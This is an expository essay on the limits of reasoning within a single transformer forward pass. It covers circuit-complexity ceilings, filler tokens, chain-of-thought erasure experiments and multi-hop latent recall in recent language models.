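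The models learned to use dots only from training data that included written chains of pair sums, which can all be calculated in parallel. When steps in the written chains depended on earlier ones, the skill almost never carried over to dots. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary questions, and Pfau and colleagues thought current models were unlikely to benefit.

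Newer models do benefit from filler tokens, without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 907 mostly easy competition maths problems and made it answer immediately. Inserting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised accuracy from 45 to 51 percent. Dots, meaningless Latin text and stating the problem five times worked about as well.

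With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the same model solved 91 percent, so filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between direct and reasoned answers. On generated arithmetic problems, 100 filler numbers even lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53 to 32 percent, although repeating the problem raised it to 68 percent.

### Is the filler only a cue?

Greenblatt's prompt explained that the filler would give "extra space to process the problem". A reader of the post objected that the explanation might simply have signalled that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt then varied the prompt. Accuracy was 50.4 percent with the explanation removed and 51.1 percent when the prompt called the filler numbers "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but none followed, accuracy was 45.8 percent, almost the same as without filler. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from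 the tokens themselves rather than from the description of them.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler tokens helped only when they came between the question and the answer, where their positions can draw on the question. Filler before the question had no effect. They also found evidence that what the model computes at the filler tokens depends on the question. Both findings are evidence against the tokens being some other kind of cue, because the exact place of such a cue should matter little and what the model computes at it should not depend on the question.

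They also ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions and replaced the keys and values at the filler dots in one run with those from the other. One question in each pair was of the form "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and the other added the same number to a different fact. With 100 dots, the swap raised the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. A general signal to try harder would be the same in both runs, so swapping it could not have this effect. The experiment shows that the model uses question-specific results stored at the dots, though not that computation accounts for the whole gain.

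In one experiment, 25 or more filler dots could substantially raise DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations, where each value depends on the one before. The best result was 61 percent, against 31 percent without filler. Dots add no serial depth, but these problems have only a few steps, which fit within the model's 60 layers. The extra positions may make each step more reliable.

Brauer and colleagues read out the intermediate values layer by layer. Across the filler dots, the values appeared in the same order of depth as in a direct answer without filler. In a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This comparison covers only one task, but it fits the view that filler spreads one pass over more positions.

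### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some designs add serial steps without writing anything. Looped transformers reuse their layers, which adds depth within a single pass. A fixed number of loops adds only a fixed amount of depth. If the number of loops grows with log n, as in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, the model can do the cup task on lists of every length.

Log n loops are enough, though log n written tokens are not, because each loop passes on more than a token does. A loop updates the vectors at every position, while a written token adds one symbol, and a circuit can try every possible short string of symbols. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) similarly finds that this kind of hidden reasoning is more efficient than text for work that can run in parallel.

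A method called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") feeds the vector from the end of one pass back in as the next input, in place of a token. Each step depends on the one before, so it adds serial depth just as a written token does, and a vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more than a token's 17 bits. After such steps, the model has had many passes to work out its answer, though the answer may look direct because no text comes before it.

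Training a chain into the weights differs from writing it out, because the finished model still answers in one pass. Researchers start with a model that writes out its steps and gradually remove the steps during training. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) tried this with four-layer transformers on tasks that require updating a state 15, 20 or 25 times. Training on final answers alone failed, while gradual removal worked, in some cases even with a single layer. But on inputs unlike those in training, these models did much worse than models that wrote out their steps. They may have learned shortcuts that suited the training examples.

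*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradually removing the written steps during training can work for parity. This is compatible with the limits on a single pass, because parity is in TC0. Such training can help a model find a one-pass method where one exists, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, no one-pass method works for cup lists of every length.

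## When does the limit reduce a direct answer to a guess?

On long lists of cup rearrangements, the best possible direct answer is right only about 1 time in 60, compared with 1 time in 120 for random guessing. This assumes a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

To show that a direct answer is usually a guess, one has to know how hard a typical list is, because the TC0 bound alone does not determine what share of lists a model would get wrong. He and colleagues worked out this difficulty by combining the bound with an older result from cryptography.

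### The ceiling of a task

A fixed-depth computation can get almost every question in a task right even when no such computation can get them all right. Suppose that nearly all entries in the list leave the cups alone, so that lists with more than three real moves are very rare. One pass can then find the real moves by counting, at every position in parallel, how many have occurred so far. It can look up the result in a table with a row for each combination of three moves, which has 1.7 million rows however long the list is. This method is close to 100 percent accurate, though it fails on lists with more than three real moves. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every other fixed-depth method fails on some lists too.

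He and colleagues therefore define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach on a given distribution of questions. For questions of length n, and circuits of depth at most d with at most nˢ gates, the ceiling is

ceilingₙ(d, s) = max Pr[C(x, r) = y(x)]

The maximum is over circuits C with threshold gates. Here x is a random question, y(x) is its correct answer, and r is a string of random bits that lets the circuit imitate sampling. The definition fixes d and s before choosing the circuit because a large enough circuit could store every answer at any single length.

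They then define three degrees of seriality, each stricter than the one before. All the examples in the table except the first depend on the conjecture.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not serial | Some fixed-depth computation answers every question | Turning a dial with 60 positions many times |
| Inherently serial | No fixed-depth computation answers every question, but one may answer nearly all | Rearranging five cups, when almost every entry leaves them alone |
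| Average-case serial | The ceiling stays below 100 percent by some fixed margin | Rearranging five cups, when all 120 rearrangements are equally likely |
| Maximally serial | The ceiling is the guessing baseline, plus an amount that becomes negligible on long lists | The same with only the 60 even rearrangements |

The cup task with all 120 rearrangements does not meet the strictest degree only because its ceiling, 1 in 60, is twice its baseline, 1 in 120. The version with only even rearrangements has 60 possible final orders, so its ceiling and baseline are both 1 in 60.

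### Why a random list is as hard as the hardest one

In *Shielding circuits with groups*, Miles and Viola (2014) studied how to protect cryptographic hardware from attackers who can observe part of its computation. They proved that if TC0 and NC1 differ, small fixed-depth circuits can barely distinguish a random list of even rearrangements from one with a known result. Their proof uses a method of disguising a list that they credit to Kilian (1988).

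Suppose a fixed-depth solver does well on random lists, and someone wants the result of one particular hard list, g₁ to gₙ. The disguise works as follows:

1. Draw n + 1 random even rearrangements, h₀ to hₙ.
2. Replace each entry gᵢ with the single rearrangement that has the same effect as undoing hᵢ₋₁, applying gᵢ and then applying hᵢ.
3. Give the new list to the solver.
4. Convert the solver's answer by applying h₀, then the answer, and then undoing hₙ.

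Each new entry ends with a random rearrangement that the next entry begins by undoing, so all of them cancel except h₀ and hₙ, which step 4 removes. Whatever the original list was, each new entry is equally likely to be any of the 60 even rearrangements, independently of the others. The solver therefore receives a random list, and its answer yields the result for the original list, even if that list was a hard one. Randomizing the list needs only small lookup tables, which can process all the entries at once.

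If the solver is right on 90 percent of random lists, one can disguise a hard list as many random lists, run the solver on all of them in parallel and take the most common answer. This would solve every list in a fixed number of levels, so TC0 and NC1 would be the same.

A solver that is only slightly better than guessing is harder to exploit, because some wrong answer may come up more often than the right one. He and colleagues solve this by using the whole pattern of errors. After step 4, each particular error has the same probability whatever the original list was, so the circuit can store these probabilities in advance. It then counts how often each of the 60 answers came up and picks the candidate that best fits the counts. Two candidates can fit equally well only if the error pattern has a certain symmetry. A5, the group of even rearrangements, is a simple group, meaning roughly that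 it does not break down into smaller ones. In such a group, the symmetry would make all 60 answers equally likely, so the solver would be right exactly 1 time in 60. Given enough copies, the circuit can therefore identify the correct answer using any solver that is right more often than that.

Therefore, for every constant k, no fixed-depth computation is right with probability greater than 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ once the lists are long enough. This relies on a slightly stronger assumption than the usual conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. That conjecture implies that each fixed-depth method fails at infinitely many lengths, while He and colleagues assume that it fails at every length beyond some point. Under TC0 ≠ NC1 alone, the limit still holds at infinitely many lengths.

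Transformers with constant precision have a similar limit, which doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Their accuracy at computing the parity of random bits is at most 50 percent plus a term that shrinks almost exponentially as the number of bits grows.

### What one pass can find out about five cups

Miles and Viola worked with A5 because the full set of 120 rearrangements has a shortcut. Every rearrangement takes either an odd or an even number of swaps, never both. Swapping the first and third cups is odd. Moving the last cup to the front is even, because it takes four swaps with neighbouring cups. A list of rearrangements is odd if it contains an odd number of odd entries, and a transformer can count those in parallel in a single pass.

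The list "swap the first and third cups; move the last cup to the front" has one odd entry, the swap, so the final order must be an odd number of swaps away from the starting order of red, blue, green, white, yellow. The correct answer, "yellow, green, blue, red, white", meets this condition. "Green, yellow, blue, red, white" is one swap away from the correct answer, so it fails the condition. One pass over a list of any length can rule out 60 of the 120 orders this way. If it then guesses among the other 60, it is right about 1.7 percent of the time.

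Under the same assumption as before, He and colleagues prove that no fixed-depth computation can achieve an accuracy noticeably better than 1 in 60 on long lists. The disguise argument still works, except that the error pattern now has to be flat only across the 60 even rearrangements. Naming one of 120 orders takes about 6.9 bits of information, and parity supplies one of them.

For the same list, a pass can therefore be right every time about whether the final order is an even rearrangement of the starting order, while its answer about what the final order is can only be a guess.

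Parity does not help answer "Where is the red cup?", because the red cup is in each of the five places in 12 of the 60 remaining orders. No other shortcut can help either. If a pass could find the red cup's place noticeably more than one time in five, it could combine this with parity, pick one of the 12 orders left, and get the full order right more often than the limit of 1 in 60. The best direct answer is therefore right about 20 percent of the time, which is roughly what Li, Liu and colleagues measured in small transformers without a chain.

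### Blind guesses, informed guesses and computed answers

A blind guess uses nothing from the particular question, so its accuracy is the guessing baseline. A model makes an informed guess when it computes something that narrows down the possible answers and then picks one that remains. It gives a computed answer when it completes the calculation within the forward pass.

These terms describe how a model arrives at an answer, which accuracy does not reliably indicate. A rounding error can make a computed answer wrong, and a guess can be right. If nine lists in ten returned the cups to their starting order, a model could guess blindly by always naming that order and be right 90 percent of the time. When the possible answers are equally likely and the pass can narrow them down to m, an informed guess is right 1 time in m. It can do better if some remaining answers are more likely than others.

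A question is beyond single-pass reach for a given model if the model cannot do better than an informed guess without intermediate tokens. Unlike the ceiling, this depends on the model's size and training as well as the task.

### What small transformers learn to do in one pass

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to combine even rearrangements in one pass. During training, the models received the correct running result at every position as well as the final answer. The researchers then measured how far into a list of rearrangements each model could get while staying at least 90 percent accurate at every position.

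| Layers | Moves tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

With two and four layers, this number stayed about the same as the lists got longer, as one would expect if depth sets the limit. The longest lists in the comparison had 128 entries, so an eight-layer model might be able to follow more than 110. Accuracy on the final answer collapsed at 16 entries with two layers and at 64 with four, but with eight layers it was still 88.6 percent at 64.

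Some models that could not reliably name the result still made informed guesses. One task combined the even rearrangements of four cups with a dial that has five positions, giving 60 possible results. One pass can in theory solve this task. On lists of 64 and 128 entries, the trained models narrowed the result to four possibilities almost every time, and named the right one 24.9 to 25.1 percent of the time. They had learned the part of the task that needs only counting, then picked at random among the four remaining possibilities.

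On the full cup task, 21 of 30 training runs with four-layer models learned to compute parity. Those models scored between 1.46 and 2.00 percent, close to the ceiling of 1.67. Nearly all the others scored between 0.68 and 0.96 percent, close to the blind-guess rate of 0.83. Training mattered a great deal. When the final answer was the only training signal, no model learned parity on lists of 16 to 64 entries, even after 120,000 training steps. And on lists of 16 entries, no model could name the order of the cups. Four layers were enough to follow about 30 even rearrangements, so depth alone probably does not explain that failure.

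A larger experiment found the same kind of partial information in pretrained language models. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, again with the running result as the target at every position. Some models learned to merge neighbouring stretches of the list, layer by layer, much like the pairwise method for the cups. Others computed parity in their early layers, using attention to pick out the odd rearrangements, and then worked out the rest by merging.

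Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy fell sharply. The models that computed parity first stayed above 98 percent accuracy on longer lists for parity than for the full order. Over a range of lengths, these models therefore reliably ruled out half the orders but no longer reliably found the right one. In the other models, both accuracies dropped at the same length. Two models with the same design could learn different methods just because they saw the training examples in a different order. A wrong direct answer may therefore be an informed guess in one model and contain no such information in another model with the same design.

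### Erasing the chain

The ceiling also limits what a model can do if an experimenter takes away its chain of thought. Under the necessity theorem, which He et al. prove, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the task's ceiling if the chain is replaced with something that does not depend on its content, such as filler tokens, random tokens or the question repeated. The model may have used thousands of passes to write the original chain, but none of that work reaches the answer. The answer comes only from a shallow process that produces the replacement, followed by one pass that answers.

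The theorem applies to any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, however it was trained. It relies only on the proof that a forward pass fits inside TC0, not on any conjecture. The conjecture is needed only to put a number on the ceiling, such as 1 in 60 for the even rearrangements.

In the experiments, small transformers that wrote out a chain of every running result were 100.0 percent accurate on even rearrangements, for lists of up to 128 entries. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.48 and 1.88 percent, against a baseline of 1.67 percent. With 10,000 test lists, chance could account for differences that small from the baseline. Models also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers scored 71 to 80 percent on lists of 32 entries with their chain and 1.4 to 1.9 percent without it.

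These results fit the theorem, but they are weak evidence that the ceiling caused the drop in accuracy. Models trained with a chain dropped just as much on the 60-position dial, where the ceiling is 100 percent, because they had only learned to read the answer off the chain. The models trained to work in one pass are a better test, because their training rewarded any shortcut that worked and they still could not follow long lists of even rearrangements.

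Another experiment shortened the chain to include only every k-th running result. Four-layer models solved the task when the chain contained every result, but stayed at the baseline when it skipped any, even if each step had to combine only two new rearrangements. Combining two is well within what four layers can do in one pass, so the models had evidently not learned to take larger steps. Amiri and colleagues found the same for parity when each step covered more than about three bits.

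Two further theorems concern the chain itself. The first implies that a fixed-depth program cannot convincingly imitate a useful chain. If a model is 95 percent accurate on long lists of even rearrangements, the program's chains can overlap with the model's by at most about 7 percent. With more overlap, the model could read the imitations and exceed the ceiling. The second is that the finished chain and the question must together contain the answer in a form that one pass can read. In the cup task, for example, the last pass only has to copy an order the model has already written.

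### Qwen3 fails well below the limit

He and colleagues also gave the even rearrangements to four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using the object-rotation task from their forced-answering experiment. For each rotation in the list, the prompt included a table showing where it leads from every orientation. They compared this with two tasks that had the same wording but different tables, one equivalent to the 60-position dial and the other to the four cups with a five-position dial. The table below gives the accuracy of Qwen3-32B on lists of four rotations.

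| Task | Ceiling on long lists | With the chain | With filler instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even rearrangements of five cups | 1 in 60 | 62% | 1% |
| Dial with 60 positions | 100% | 60% | 1% |
| Four cups and a dial | 100% | 65% | 3% |

Without their chains, the smaller models were also close to the 1.7 percent baseline. Short chains did not help either, and accuracy on the even rearrangements began to rise only when the model could write at least 512 tokens.

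The computational limit cannot explain the failures on the two comparison tasks. It does not explain the failure on the even rearrangements either, because combining four of them takes only two rounds of pairwise merging, and a four-layer transformer trained for the task can track about 30 of them. But each rotation was a single familiar token for the small transformers, while Qwen3 had to look up every result in unfamiliar tables. To use the shortcut for the dial, Qwen3 would also have had to detect that the tables were equivalent to addition.

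Qwen3's direct answers were therefore close to guesses on questions whose answers a network of its depth could in principle compute. He and colleagues had expected the models to lose almost no accuracy on the two comparison tasks, and concluded that the models solved all three tasks by stepping through the list in writing. Even with a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the even rearrangements fell to 29 percent for eight rotations and 4 percent for sixteen.

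### Maths problems with an unknown ceiling

Nobody knows where the limit on direct answers lies for ordinary maths problems. He et al. measured how much accuracy models lost when their chains of thought were replaced with filler. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, they tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent. On the AIME, a harder American school competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 paper and 69 on the 2025 one.

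The researchers interpret the remaining accuracy as the share of problems that a model can solve without serial computation. That is too strong, because a forward pass has dozens of layers of serial computation, and a model might also have memorised or guessed an answer. The loss of accuracy also doesn't show that the other problems can't be solved in one pass, because a model that has learned to depend on its chain can fail without it on problems that have a one-pass solution, as with Qwen3 and the dial.

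When Qwen3-32B was given the first half of its chain of thought on the 2024 AIME, it was right on 33 percent of attempts, and the correct answer already appeared in the text on 38 percent. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60 and 68 percent. The model seems to have done little more than copy an answer already there, and it rarely finished the remaining work in one pass.

Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy about as much as erasing the chain, although the correct answer still appeared in 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled texts. The same pattern held in 19 versions of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning, including some trained on random rewards.

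However, a loss of accuracy after shuffling reveals little about the chain. In a construction by He and colleagues, two transformers write identical chains and are always right. After the tokens are shuffled, one is still always right because it picks the most frequent result in the chain. The other first checks that the chain is in its usual order and gives a fixed answer if it is not, so its accuracy falls to about 1 in 60.

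## Does the limit bind current models on questions of ordinary length?

The limit usually doesn't bind current models on questions of ordinary length. The theorems about TC0 concern questions that can grow without end, and a network with a few dozen layers could in principle follow quite a long list of cup rearrangements in one pass. But current models give wrong direct answers to much shorter questions, often because training has not given them a method that works in one pass, or because the pass cannot retrieve a fact the model knows.

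### The case against applying the theorems

Even if TC0 and NC1 differ, the shortest cup list that a given transformer gets wrong could have a hundred entries or a hundred billion. Most questions are only a few sentences long, and large models often have 60 or more layers to process them. So a critic can accept the theorems and still deny that they explain any real model's mistakes.

The theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu is even further from practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates how long a prompt would have to be before that theorem guarantees failure for Qwen-2.5-7B, a 28-layer model. The required number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits.

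Memorisation is another problem. A model that has stored the answers to a finite set of questions can look each one up in a single pass, however many steps it would take to work out. This seems to happen with public tests. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 directly answer problems from three well-known sources of competition maths. It got 80 to 90 percent right, and its success rate was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. A model working out the answers should do worse on harder problems, so Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of memorisation and assembled the set of 907 problems from easier or more obscure competitions.

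But a model can memorise only a limited number of answers. There are about 25 billion possible lists of five cup rearrangements and about 6 × 10²⁰ possible lists of ten, and the second figure is far larger than any model's parameter count. A model that is reliably right on random lists of ten must be calculating something. Memorisation is therefore a small worry for freshly generated questions, though a serious one for published benchmarks.

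### How far a given number of layers can reach

Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how many layers are enough for a group of tasks that includes the cups. Their transformer uses the pairwise method, and each doubling of the list costs four more layers. For a list of n entries, the number of layers is

layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Layers | Longest list that some transformer of this depth can follow, by this formula |
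|---|---|
| 32 | 64 entries |
| 60 | 8,192 entries |
| 80 | 262,144 entries |

The paper's introduction gives higher figures, 107 entries for 32 layers and about 440,000 for 80, because it leaves out the rounding. Written out in English, 262,144 rearrangements would fill several thousand pages. The formula counts each rearrangement as one token, so a model reading English would also need some layers to work out what each one does.

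These figures are guarantees, and a better construction might go further. No theorem implies that a 32-layer transformer must fail at 65 entries.

A transformer can determine whether a network of n points contains a path between two of them using 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for more than two billion. However, this construction also needs n³ filler tokens, which is about two million for 128 points and an impossible number for two billion.

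In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved a similar result for a transformer that searches a network by writing down one move at a time. Before each move, a model with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) links ahead, so a ten-layer model can look 129 links ahead.

All these results show only that suitable weights exist. To see what training finds, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of even rearrangements of five objects. For each depth, they recorded how far into a list the best model stayed at least 95 percent accurate. The results fitted the formula

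layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so doubling the list took about five extra layers, close to the four in the theory. At 24 layers the formula gives a little over 300 entries. Making the vectors longer helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling their length added only about seven entries.

The objection about length is therefore right about what is possible. Sixty layers are enough for a network to follow ten rearrangements in one pass, so if a general-purpose model with 60 layers cannot do it, the number of layers is not the reason. But these small models were trained on nothing else, while a general-purpose model's training may have included very few such lists.

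### Shortcuts that work on some inputs

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studied how a transformer can imitate an automaton, the kind of machine with a fixed number of states that can do the cup task. A shortcut here is a way to compute the machine's state after n symbols with far fewer than n layers.

They proved that a shortcut with about log n layers always exists, and that for many automata, including the one for parity, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. Their general construction needed different weights for each input length and a simplified type of transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal later removed both restrictions.

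Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary training produces brittle shortcuts. A network that computes parity by counting the ones may have learned which totals are odd only for totals that were common in training. It can then be almost perfect on typical strings but fail on strings of the same length with an unusual number of ones. So whether one pass can answer a question may depend on details unrelated to the number of steps.

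### Beyond the reach of what, and on which questions?

People can mean three different things when they say that a question is beyond single-pass reach.

They may mean a proof about a family of questions. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can follow cup lists of every length. This holds however the model is trained, but it doesn't identify any particular list that a model can't follow.

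They may instead be reporting a measurement. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, without its chain of thought, did only about as well as guessing when naming an object's orientation after four rotations. This result covers one model, one set of questions and one way of asking. A new version of the model or a different prompt could change it.

Or they may be talking about one question, such as where the cups end up after one particular list. Taken literally, this claim is hard to make sense of, because no single question is too hard for one pass in the sense that the theorems use. For any question, there is a network that prints the right answer whatever the input. For example, a network that always prints "yellow, green, blue, red, white" is right about any list that leads to that order, even one with a million entries.

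Even for a specified model, the probability that a forward pass assigns to the right answer doesn't show whether the question is beyond the model's reach. If the probability is high, the model may have calculated the answer, memorized it or made a lucky guess. If it is low, the model may have a good method that failed on this occasion. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the model's answers to other questions. Saying that a question is beyond a model's reach therefore has to mean that it belongs to a family of questions on which the model does no better than an informed guess.

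Whether a question is beyond the reach of a direct answer depends on which family of questions it is grouped with, and every question belongs to many families. For example, a list of a thousand entries, 998 of which leave the cups alone, belongs both to the family of all thousand-entry lists and to the family of lists with at most three real moves. Even the best direct answers would be right only about 1 time in 60 on random lists from the first family, but one pass can be right every time on lists from the second.

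The appropriate family is the set of questions on which the model uses the same method. A model that finds the real moves and ignores the rest can answer this list, even though it fails on almost every other list of the same length. An experimenter can look for the family by changing the question's details and checking whether the direct answer is still correct. Behaviour alone may not identify the family, since two methods can give the same answers on every variant the experimenter tries.

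### Arithmetic in one pass

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many steps models could carry out before replying. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model then received a list of these words and had to give the sum of their numbers. The researchers searched for the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

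Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all fell short of 80 percent with two words when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled about 200 words, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, and GPT-5 handled more than 1,000.

The task is not inherently sequential, though Sinha and colleagues connect this result to the theorems on sequential tasks. One pass can look up all the words at once, and adding many numbers is in TC0. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B answered perfectly when there was only one word. So they failed with two because of what they had learned, and Sinha and colleagues note that fine-tuning might change the results.

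Later models do well on a similar task that uses facts from memory instead of the dictionary. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 86 percent when the prompt stated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89 percent with filler tokens.

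Kurtulush compared direct and reasoned answers on standard tests, using three models from 2024 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For most tests, a limit of 32 tokens kept the models from writing out their working. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, comes with worked solutions, so Kurtulush could sort the problems by the number of calculations in each solution. The table shows Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy.

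| Calculations in the solution | Direct answers | Reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more (14 problems) | 7% | 93% |

Harder competition problems showed a similar but more gradual decline. On two multiple-choice tests that mostly require knowledge, reasoning added less than five percentage points for every model, though the models may have seen some of those questions in training.

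To check for memorisation, Kurtulush used a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers. Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 40 to 30 percent when it answered directly and from 94 to 90 percent when it reasoned first. Memorised answers may therefore explain some of the direct score, but they do not explain why reasoning helps so much.

Kurtulush attributes the decline to the transformer's architecture and labels both sets of maths problems "P-complete". But only a family of problems with no maximum length can be P-complete, and these are finite sets of short questions. The number of calculations is also an imperfect measure of serial depth, because some calculations can run in parallel. A network with enough layers would show the same kind of decline if each calculation had a small chance of error. The results show how much these models depend on written working, but not that they had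 too few layers.

### How the range of direct answers has grown

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, measured a model's direct maths ability by how long a typical AIME entrant would need for problems the model gets right half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 this was 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of minutes.

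Greenblatt's other results show the same growth. On the 907 competition problems, direct accuracy without filler was 10 percent for Claude Haiku 3, 20 percent for GPT-4.1, 37 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 45 percent for Opus 4.5. If the trend has continued, the best models of late 2026 can directly answer half the problems that take such a student about nine minutes. This is hard to check because users cannot turn off reasoning on some of the strongest models.

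The time a person takes to solve a problem is only a rough guide to its serial depth. Opus 4.5 correctly answered how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, which takes few steps for a model that knows the formula. Opus 4.5 failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, although there are only 90 three-digit palindromes and a wide network could test them all at once.

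In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does a simple sum in one pass. They broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, and mapped which features influenced which others. They then checked the map by suppressing or activating features in the model itself.

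When the model adds 36 and 59, two groups of features work in parallel. One group estimates that the sum is in the low nineties. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Later features combine the estimate with the last digit to give 95.

This method is wide and shallow, much like the lookup tables in the proof that a forward pass fits inside TC0. It also avoids carrying digits between columns, the sequential part of the method children learn. Yet when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. The method a model describes can therefore differ from the one it uses in a single pass.

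### Linking one fact to another

Adding two recalled numbers needs little depth, because the model can retrieve both at once. In other questions, one fact determines which fact to look up next, and researchers count each lookup as a hop. Greenblatt's January 2026 tests included this three-hop question: what is the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Pushkin died? Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

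With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 percent, and the much older GPT-4 scored 10 and 4 percent. No model did clearly better than chance with four hops. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its answer and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning remained hidden.

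Depth appears to matter here, because the models did much better when they could retrieve the facts in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89 percent on sums of two facts but 36 percent when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86 to 7 percent.

Tests of this kind can easily overestimate a model's ability. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because that country often appears in texts about the actress, without finding the year. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts for the same reason.

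Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a two-hop computation when it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate result therefore affected the answer, although the model never wrote it down. The researchers also found a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes in the same pass.

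Models may need a great deal of training before they can do this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models for a person's birth year. In the two-hop version, they could find the year only through another person. Every model was at least 99 percent accurate on the one-hop version. On the two-hop version, most were close to random guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage.

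The broadest recent results come from *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 open models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters with reasoning turned off. One set of questions tested memory by linking real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Each model was tested only on the questions whose steps it could answer separately. Another condition stated the facts in the prompt under invented names, along with 16 similar chains as decoys.

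On two-hop questions, the three main models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, were right every time when the facts were in the prompt and 37 to 64 percent of the time when they had to recall the facts from memory. On questions that required four or more hops from memory, none scored above 12 percent.

### Too many steps, no method or no access to the fact

These experiments make it possible to separate three reasons for a wrong direct answer.

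A model can run out of steps before it reaches the answer. Detkov and colleagues found that, with the facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy was 99 percent for three hops, 81 percent for four, 58 percent for five and 29 percent for six. If each extra hop had added the same small risk of error, accuracy would still have been about 98 percent at six. The sharp fall looks more like what would happen if the model followed one link at a time until it ran out of layers, although long chains may also have been rare in training. In either case, the failure depends on the method, because merging links in pairs would take only three rounds for six links, and a deep model has many more layers than that requires.

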